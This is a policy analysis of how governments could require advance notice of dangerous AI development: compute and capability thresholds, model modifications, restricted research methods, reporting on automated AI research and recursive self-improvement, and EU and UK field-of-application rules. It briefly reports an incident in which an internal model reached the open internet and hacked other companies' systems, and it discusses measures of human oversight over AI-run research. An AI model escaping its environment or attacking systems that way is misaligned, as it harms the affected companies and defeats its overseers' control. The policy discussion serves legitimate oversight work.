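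Even a company that tests thoroughly may learn of a capability late. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that models' overall performance improves smoothly with compute, while particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly. Critics reply that the jumps come from the scoring, because gradual progress looks sudden when a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. *Frontier AI Regulation* responds that an exactly correct answer is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict the ability. On either view, a developer cannot reliably list a model's abilities before training it, so the dispute matters less for a notification duty than it seems.

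Developers may not know all of a model's abilities even when they release it. For example, users discovered that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. A capability test therefore gives later warning than a compute threshold, but the warning can still come early enough to be useful. Companies commonly save copies of a model during a long training run. If they tested those copies, they could report a dangerous ability before the run ended.

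### Changes to an existing model

Many new models are modest revisions of old ones, and a sensible rule would spare them the full procedure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does this by comparing them with a model that already counts as safe. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only five to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on capabilities as well as compute.

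A company first chooses a "safe reference model". This must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The company must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then compares the new model with the reference for one type of risk at a time, such as cyberattacks. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

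- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- the new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If the new model passes, the company does not have to hire outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company can also skip the report updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the company has six months to find another or to apply the full procedure.

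This is a novelty test in reverse, since a company earns relief by showing that nothing important is new. *Frontier AI Regulation* had considered a similar comparison and found a serious difficulty. A model trained with less compute and data than a safe one might still be riskier because it used a better algorithm, so a regulator would have to tell trivial differences from dangerous ones. The code reduces this difficulty by comparing how the finished models behave as well as how developers made them. The comparison works well for deciding how much scrutiny a release needs, but it cannot give early warning of a project because developers cannot test the new model's behavior until the model exists.

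The EU uses a different test when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a new model if its modification causes a "significant change" in the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

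The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it can miss very large modifications and dangerous ones. For a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore modify it with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a whole model with systemic risk, without triggering the presumption. Another company might need only a tiny fraction of that to specialise the model in virus design. The broader test of significant change could still cover both, but someone would have to notice the modifications. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that few current modifications are likely to meet the one-third test.

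Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that, under the guidelines, a company that keeps developing its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it adds. This avoids repeated paperwork, but a company that has already notified a model could change it almost beyond recognition without giving a second notice under the AI Act. The code of practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, and to finish the update before releasing a deliberate change.

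US bills leave the question to officials. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover anyone who substantially modifies a covered model so that it meets the department's threshold. If that threshold is based on abilities, it would cover a dangerous modification that uses too little compute to meet the EU's threshold. The company making the modification would then have to test for the danger, and small companies may not know how.

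### New methods

Europe already has a limited test based on new methods. Companies that follow the European Commission's code of practice must tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks, such as new model designs that use compute more efficiently and techniques that make it easier to train a model across distant computers. This part of the report is due by the time the company releases the model, although a company acting in good faith may send most of the report up to 15 working days late.

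The code also requires a broad outline of the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and of how its more advanced models may differ. Regular updates should keep that outline fairly up to date for the most capable models. The code is voluntary and the outline can be very general, but this requirement comes closer to advance notice of research than anything in the AI Act itself.

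*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal definition of new AI methods, many of which it would ban. The paper drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

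Limits on compute would not restrict capabilities for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate as Barnett, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. They also cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years' progress in one step. A regulator can plan for a steady decline but might get no warning of a jump that large.

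Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four categories of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly advance it towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train AI across scattered computers outside monitored sites, or to evade the treaty's compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

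The chip categories are included because more efficient chips use less electricity and would make a secret data centre easier to hide. These categories are also easier to apply, because chip designers work towards a target for speed or power use and so know from the start that they are trying to build a more efficient chip. Someone testing a new training method may have no idea whether it will save 2% of the compute or 90%.

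A research division within the treaty's technical body would classify all restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it. The draft has no test for telling the two apart and leaves that decision to the division. A government that wanted only information could adopt the controlled category without the prohibitions, though even controlled research involves more supervision than a notification duty as defined here.

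Article VIII also expressly permits and encourages research for particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The field of application is normally a reason to report research, but here it exempts research from an innovation criterion. This would remove many false alarms with little effort, because a team training a program to read X-rays knows the program's purpose and can see at once that the work is probably exempt.

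The exemption suits a treaty against superintelligence much better than a general warning system. The permitted list includes drug discovery, but a drug-discovery program generated designs for the 40,000 poisons. A government worried about both superintelligence and chemical weapons would have to change the list before adopting it.

The exemption also requires that the research not advance "general cognitive capabilities", a condition that is hard to apply. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer chiefly as a better way to translate between languages, which looks like a specific application. An official reading the research plan that year would very likely have exempted the most important AI method of the decade. With hindsight, the condition would have ruled out the exemption, but nobody could have known that at the time of the decision.

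### When nobody knows what a result is worth

The same difficulty affects any rule that depends on how important a method will turn out to be. Researchers try many ideas, most of them fail, and the successful ones can look modest at first. As Barnett's catalogue showed, many can also start on a single server, where no compute threshold would reveal them.

Replacing "dramatically" with a number would only partly clarify the criterion. Suppose developers had to report any method that cuts the compute needed by at least a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gain was below that threshold at a modest level of performance and far above it at a higher level, so whether its inventors had to report it would have depended on the level at which they measured. An authority would have to specify the scale of the comparison as well as the size of the gain, and measuring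 at the scale of frontier models would cost far more than most researchers can afford.

The objection is weaker for large companies, which test promising ideas on models of several sizes before risking an expensive training run on them. By the time a company adopts a new method for its next large model, it has good reason to think the method works. A government could require notice at that point. It would then learn of the method before the first large model to use it was finished, though perhaps too late to keep the idea from spreading.

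The simplest remedy for the remaining cases is to require researchers to report a result after they find it. Even Scher and colleagues, who would prohibit much of this research, expect people to make restricted discoveries by accident, and their Article IX requires governments to set up a secure way to report and contain them. Researchers would then have to recognise the importance of something they had already found, which is easier than predicting it. But this may take years, and someone else may be the first to recognise it. If a university publishes a method that seems minor and a company later finds that it greatly improves large models, only the company has anything significant to report, and by then the method is already public.

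Under Article VIII, the research division would answer questions from researchers who are unsure what is restricted or where the line between controlled and prohibited work lies. Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear secrecy. Information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone discovers it, even in a private laboratory, so an agency has to decide case by case where the boundary lies. The EU's narrower equivalent is the exception for models above the compute threshold. The July 2025 guidelines set up a formal procedure for this exception, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

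Rulings would help careful researchers with borderline projects, but not those who mistakenly think their idea is trivial, because they would have no reason to ask for one. The workload could also be heavy. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If one in ten of them asked one question a year, the authority would have to answer 28 every working day. Its staff would need to understand new methods as well as their inventors did. Published answers would guide other researchers, but they would also show rivals which ideas the authority considered powerful.

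Officials could instead keep a list of reportable methods and revise it as the field changes, which both the draft treaty and the House bill allow. Researchers would know what they had to report, but officials could list only methods that someone had already recognised. The first use of an important method would be missed, and if the method became standard, every later use would be a false alarm until officials removed it from the list. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a list of dangerous capabilities could be too rigid for a fast-moving field, and that regulators might keep expanding it until it overburdened developers. It suggests that legislators specify the factors officials must weigh before adding an entry, a precaution that would also suit a list of methods.

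Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors check whether the medium-sized training runs allowed under their treaty use only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. Any method missing from the list would then count as new, and nobody would have to predict its importance. A notification rule could require developers to report any run above a certain size that uses an unlisted method. Small experiments would still go unreported, and the authority would have to decide how much a team can alter an approved method before it becomes a different one. If every adjustment counted, developers would have to report nearly every serious training run.

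## Use of AI to carry out AI research

A list of reportable methods only works if someone can recognise which methods matter. In 2026 several groups proposed basing the requirement on who or what does the research instead. Companies would have to report on automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that improve AI.

These proposals followed a rapid change in how the leading companies work. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In early 2025 the share had been in the low single digits of percent (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026, *How to govern self-improving AI*). In September OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system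 that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for automated AI development. The letter called for an international effort to develop ways to "pace" this development, which roughly means being able to limit its speed. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found real evidence that automation is advancing, but much less evidence about how far it will speed up AI progress. If the speed-up is dramatic, they think dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared defences, and people could lose oversight of the research.

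### Between the two families of criteria

Officials worry that automated AI research will produce more powerful AI sooner, which could then be dangerous in any field. A criterion for such research resembles a domain criterion because it names a field in which companies use AI, but in biology or cyber security, officials worry about what someone might do with the results in that field. The concern about automated AI research is about innovation, yet the usual innovation criteria don't capture it either. A company could improve its next model much faster than before by having last year's model run thousands of routine experiments, even if neither the model nor any single experiment involved anything new.

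A compute threshold for individual training runs would miss AI research carried out by AI. If AI agents run 10,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, they use 10^25 FLOP in total, which is the EU's threshold for a single model, but each experiment falls far below that threshold. Unlike a training run, automation also has no obvious starting date, because a company's researchers may hand over their work to AI gradually over several years.

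### The August 2026 blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* contains a detailed proposal for requiring developers to report automated AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published the paper on 10 August, after several cyber incidents involving AI. The paper lists five areas of risk that developers must manage: weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research. It sets out a separate disclosure programme only for automated AI research.

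The group has three reasons for this. First, faster AI research could worsen all the other risks and make safety standards outdated before regulators can revise them. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so a government that waits will find it harder to start collecting information. Third, nobody yet knows whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence have reasons to keep it private.

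The duty would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, or has begun a training run intended to use that much;
- it has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

The spending test is better for early warning than the revenue test in the state laws, because it covers a well-funded start-up with no sales once it begins a large enough training run. The blueprint also explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally. However, the blueprint misses a company that rents a rival's model to automate its research and trains its own models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If automated research makes training much more efficient, such companies will become more important. The blueprint partly allows for this by requiring the regulator to revise the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually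 replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

The group modelled its reporting system on two forms that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Form 10-Q is a quarterly report, and companies use Form 8-K to announce important events, usually within four business days.

Each quarter, a developer would report how far it has automated four broad categories of its AI research. Legislators would fix the categories in law, and the regulator would decide the subcategories and the exact measurements. Safety, evaluation and oversight is the only category the blueprint names. The main measurement would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category. Developers could add estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI's work replaced, but only as a supplement, because outsiders can check computer records more easily than such estimates.

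They would also have to report what share of the AI's outputs a person examines, and whether human oversight is meaningful. The blueprint's test of meaningful oversight asks whether:

- people can and do step in before the AI's work feeds into further research;
- the AI produces work slowly enough, and in small enough amounts, for a supervisor to assess each action properly;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
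- the review procedures give people real control over the AI's decisions.

If automation changes materially between quarterly reports, the developer would have to file an extra report within four business days of discovering the change. The report would give measurements of the change and list any safety measures it triggered under the developer's own safety framework.

The blueprint's weakest point is that it gives no number for a "material" change. Form 8-K mostly lists specific events that a company can hardly fail to notice, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, but automation can increase gradually. Suppose the share of research compute that AI agents control rises by two percentage points a week. No single week's increase looks material, but the total over a 13-week quarter is 26 points. If the regulator defined a material change as ten points since the last report, the company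 would have to file in the fifth week. Without such a number, it could reasonably wait for the quarterly report.

The reports would be confidential, but developers would have to publish summaries for the safety category and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. Developers could be penalized for a knowingly false report, but never for a truthful report by itself. This part of the blueprint is close to a pure notification duty, but it belongs to a much stricter package that includes binding safety standards, government inspections and an emergency power to halt development, so a company's answers could have serious consequences.

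### Where routine assistance ends

Almost every AI researcher now uses AI tools, so a reporting trigger has to distinguish ordinary assistance from uses that officials need to know about. Many of the proposals base the trigger on recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as a loop in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. By this definition, an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug is making routine use of AI, because the loop begins only when the resulting gains help to produce the next ones.

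The institute, a US think tank, launched its project on the subject in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the project, discusses how to separate routine development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. It makes sense to consider configurations because the institute expects self-improvement to come from many gains that build on each other, in the models, their tools and the software that coordinates them. A test of the model alone could miss a company that connects 1,000 copies of an ordinary model and lets them edit its training code.

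A legislature can't simply adopt the Institute for Security and Technology's threshold yet. The institute acknowledged in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that there were no agreed signals for when recursive self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

The definitions in use also differ greatly in scope. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI applies the term to AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors. Every leading company probably uses AI this way already. Ginns and colleagues reserve the term for a system that proposes, carries out, evaluates and adopts changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. A company could stay outside that definition indefinitely by having one employee formally approve the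 changes.

A scale avoids the need for a single threshold. The Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", Huxiu, 2026) proposes five levels, each with its own rules.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra restriction |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; compulsory outside testing |
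| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the strictest safeguards for every experiment |

A notification duty could naturally begin at level 3 or 4. The commentary places the public examples known by July 2026 well below level 5. But the definitions of the levels still rely on imprecise words such as "most", and one company may have agents working at several levels on the same day.

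On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead work on international technical standards. According to Constantin, the standards could cover how to measure progress towards self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how companies classify and report incidents. OpenAI stressed that the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether to write the standards into law.

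A notification duty is compatible with all of this, since it requires no permission either. Common standards would also fill a gap in the American blueprint, because a regulator cannot compare automation at two companies that measure it differently. But OpenAI would be helping to write standards for its own work, and a company could ignore any standard it found inconvenient until a government adopted it.

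### What a government could measure

The most obvious measure, the share of research that AI does, depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of its new code, but Ginns and colleagues cite a company figure of 26% for the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. If a law required developers to report once AI did half of their research, Anthropic would have to report under the first measure but not the second.

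The share of compute is easier to audit, but it can fall even when AI agents are doing more work. Suppose agents control 30,000 of a company's 100,000 research chips, or 30%. The next quarter they control 40,000, but the company has also started a large training run that people planned, bringing the total to 160,000. The agents' share has fallen to 25%, although they are doing a third more work. Officials should therefore ask for the amounts as well as the share. Even then, they would learn little about who has the ideas, because proposing an experiment takes far less computing than running it.

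A large share of the work also need not mean much faster progress. If AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, research becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. However fast the AI is, it cannot double the pace of research unless it does at least half of the work. This formula assumes that the company does the same research as before. In practice, cheap AI labour also lets it run experiments it would otherwise have skipped, some of which will be useless. Ginns and colleagues note that OpenAI reported an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher over five months of 2026, but OpenAI itself doubts that overall progress will grow as fast.

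Officials could instead measure the speed-up itself. This is closest to what worries them, but a company can detect a faster trend only after some months, and must then work out how much of the change AI caused. Fist and colleagues noted in August that Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster progress while those of Epoch AI, an independent research group, did not.

Measuring the degree of human review avoids this problem. Suppose agents propose 6,000 changes to the training software each day, and 20 reviewers can properly assess 30 each. The reviewers can check 600, or 10%. If the number of proposals doubles, the share falls to 5%, and officials can see that oversight is weakening without deciding whether research has become faster. A company could improve its figure by telling reviewers to skim, so the blueprint also covers whether they have time to assess each action. I would put more weight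 on this measure than on the others for a first reporting rule, but it is little help in predicting how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on model performance, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

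*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 rise above the old pace of 1, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

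These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speed-up from AI as an early-warning threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a large speed-up that fell short of that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

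METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis.

If a law had required notice at the same threshold, Anthropic could have defended either filing in August or waiting until November, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A law could reduce this freedom by specifying the index, the comparison period and the margin of error, and by requiring notice when a factor of two is plausible rather than when the company considers it proven. A trigger based on expected progress gives earlier warning, but officials would find it hard to show that a company had misreported its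 expectations.

The choice of number matters too. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects to an OpenAI threshold that requires a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. If "several" means six, the company would make as much progress before crossing the line as it used to make in two and a half years, and the critique estimates roughly three. Six months at Anthropic's twofold pace would amount to one year. The critique argues that another OpenAI threshold, which depends on a model outperforming the best human researchers, would also come too late.

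The public can't check most of the reasoning in Anthropic's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since competitors could use evidence about what makes research faster. Salvaggio is more suspicious, pointing to METR's close ties with the industry and Anthropic's hopes for a $1.4 trillion valuation. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. An outside check is valuable because a company may want its research to look fast if it is about to sell shares, or slow if it fears regulation.

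A confidential report to government could include the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and the government could check it without a huge agency. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Repeating the exercise at five companies every quarter would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen staff. Finding people with the right expertise and keeping them independent of the companies would probably be harder than paying them.

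### Compulsory reports, voluntary disclosure and bans

Fist and colleagues want much of the same information as Americans for Responsible Innovation, including how companies divide compute between AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and how often people review each kind of task. But they advise against a legal mandate and want companies to publish the information voluntarily. They would limit compulsory public disclosure to risk management, such as safety frameworks, and they support bills that require confidential incident reports to government. Voluntary publication would let outside researchers use the data and would avoid creating a new regulator that someone might misuse.

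The redactions at Anthropic are a reason not to rely on companies' goodwill. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, yet most of the best evidence stayed private, and a less cooperative company could refuse access altogether. Existing incident-reporting rules would not fill the gap. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

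Sceptics can also object that a government should not build a reporting system around full recursive self-improvement, which may never happen. Anthropic itself writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not arrived and is not inevitable. Shortages of chips or data could slow progress even if AI does all of the research. This is a good argument against drastic restrictions but a weaker one against reporting, because the reports would help to settle the question. If automation stalls, the quarterly figures should show it. The blueprint's scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

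Some legislators want to ban using AI to carry out AI research. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover AI that people already use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

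Supporters of the broader bill can reply that precursor traits are supposed to appear before superintelligence does, so a list that no existing system came close to meeting might give no warning. They also want to pause advanced development, so they intend some effect on today's leading systems. That does not justify outlawing harmless products. A ban on self-improvement avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns what developers do in their laboratories, but the law would have to define self-improvement. OpenAI's broad description could prohibit the way AI companies now write software, and if the definition required that no human be involved, a company could escape the ban with a token reviewer.

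A broad definition does much less harm in a reporting requirement than in a ban, because a company it covers unintentionally has to file a report but can continue its work. Congress could therefore require reports starting at a fairly low level of automation and use them to decide whether to ban any narrower activity.

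## Criteria based on the field of application

A rule on automated AI research covers one field in which companies use AI, while most AI laws list several, such as hiring, policing, medicine or power supply. Legislators usually wrote these lists to protect people from unfair decisions and faulty products. A government that wants early warning of dangerous research can also list fields, but it may need different ones.

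The entries can be broad, such as "education", or narrow, such as "software that marks school exams". A broad entry covers more routine work, while a narrow one makes it easier for a developer to describe a project so that it falls just outside the entry.

Legislators also need a test that links a piece of work to the list. They can ask whether:

- the developer intends the work for a listed field;
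- anyone could use it there, whatever the developer intends;
- someone already does use it there.

Suppose the list of fields that require reporting includes police work, and a company develops a face recognition program that it sells for sorting holiday photographs. If the duty to report depends on intended use, the company has nothing to report. If it depends on possible use, the company must report, and so must nearly everyone else who works on face recognition. If it depends on actual use, the duty begins when a police force buys the program, perhaps years after the research ended.

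A recent EU ban combines the first two tests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered any system that its provider intends for this purpose. It covers other systems only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban concerns products and, according to its recitals, should not stop anyone from developing the technical capability. A notification duty could still use similar wording, requiring a report when a developer intends a listed use or when ordinary testing would reveal one. The second condition could be applied only once there was a model to test.

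Finally, someone must be able to amend the list. The laws of the EU, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea differ on this point and on whether they cover research.

### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, where a failure could injure someone. The second is AI for particular uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for instance, the annex lists software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms.

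The registration duty applies to the Annex III group. A provider first compares the system's intended purpose with the annex, then checks whether an exception applies. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and the public cannot see the database entries for policing and border control.

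A provider that relies on the exception must register too. This is useful because officials would otherwise never hear of a company that had wrongly excused itself. The European Commission wanted to abolish this requirement to save companies money. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a March draft of the amendments, restored it in a simpler form, and the final law kept it. Providers no longer have to summarise why they think the exception applies or list the countries where they offer the system. Officials can still see which exception a provider relies on and request its full assessment.

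The European Union also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

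The amending law does not give a separate date for registration. But a provider can register a system as high-risk, or as an exception, only once the rules that define these categories apply, so the duty to register will most likely have no practical effect before December 2027. Even then the database will be incomplete, because a provider that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before that date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

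The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of parliament, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It could add a new kind of exam software, for example, but the EU would need to pass another law to add the design of viruses, because none of the eight areas covers biology.

### Research under the AI Act

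Two provisions keep most research out of these rules, and the 2026 amendments left both unchanged. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. A university studying bias in hiring software can use the first exemption, and a company building such software to sell can use the second.

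Neither exemption covers testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions. To try its software on real applicants before launch, the company must normally send a testing plan to the national authority, obtain approval and register the test. In some countries, approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. This is the closest the Act's rules based on field of application come to requiring advance notice of research. It is stricter than a notification duty because the company has to wait, but it applies only at the last stage of development.

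Researchers can also lose the exemptions by publishing, according to Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*. Suppose the university team puts its experimental hiring program on a website so that others can check the results. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model combined with a user interface is an AI system, and the purpose of this one is on the high-risk list.
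2. Article 2(6) protects developing the system and putting it into service, but does not mention releasing it to the public.
3. Article 2(8) stops protecting a project once the system is on the market.
4. Something can be on the market even if it is free, as long as its supplier acts "in the course of a commercial activity".
5. The team may therefore be a provider, with all a provider's duties, including registration, risk management and years of documentation.

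Open-source licences would not help, because the Act's exemption for open-source software excludes high-risk systems. Major AI conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, so the problem could affect many people.

Step 4 is the weakest, because an academic team that shares a program once, for free, is not obviously engaged in commercial activity. Under the EU's guide to its product laws, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding argue that "commercial" must have a broad meaning in the Act, since the high-risk list includes many uses by public bodies, which a narrow meaning would leave out. But the Act already covers public bodies that build systems for their own use, because this counts as "putting into service", which the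 Act defines without a commercial condition. The broad reading is therefore less necessary than they suggest. Their argument is stronger for company laboratories, which often release free models partly to promote their business.

They also answer the objection that the Act is a product safety law and that scientific papers are not products. In their view, the Act goes further than ordinary product safety law because it protects fundamental rights, and an AI system that keeps adapting may never be "finished". They concede that some AI systems may be too dangerous to publish, but they think rules written for manufacturers are a poor way to identify them. They also accept that research organisations are unlikely to face enforcement, but their main fear is that university lawyers will advise against publication as a precaution.

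They suggest ways for researchers to reduce the risk, though none is certain to work. A team could release only the model's weights, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. It could also state that the program is for research only, or write that limit into the licence. They ask the Commission to confirm which of these measures are valid.

If they are right, registration would be counterproductive for early warning. Officials can already read published research without it, while the unpublished research they cannot read would stay exempt. Researchers would also have a new reason not to publish.

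### The United Kingdom's three purposes

Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires anyone buying a large enough stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive areas to notify the government. AI is one of these areas, and the list explicitly covers research.

The UK Government's *National Security and Investment* (2021) sums up a consultation that drew 94 formal responses on all the areas. It reports that most respondents on AI found the first proposed definition, which referred to cognitive functions and "complex tasks", too broad. Many pointed out that the risk depends on how sensitive the outcome is rather than how complex the task is. Several wanted to drop AI from the list altogether because it is an underlying technology used in many sectors, not a sector in itself.

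The government kept AI on the list, arguing that the other 16 areas would not cover all its risks. But it accepted the point about complexity and limited the definition to companies that research, develop or produce AI for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. In effect, it replaced a rough measure of how advanced the AI was with a list of purposes. The regulations that took effect in January 2022 use this list.

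The purposes vary greatly in breadth. A start-up that counts seabirds in drone photographs identifies objects, so anyone who buys it may have to notify the government. The definition of cyber security, however, refers to activities that protect networks and their users. Read literally, it includes a program that finds weaknesses to repair them but not one that its maker intends only for attacks, though the latter might be covered by another area on the list, military and dual-use goods.

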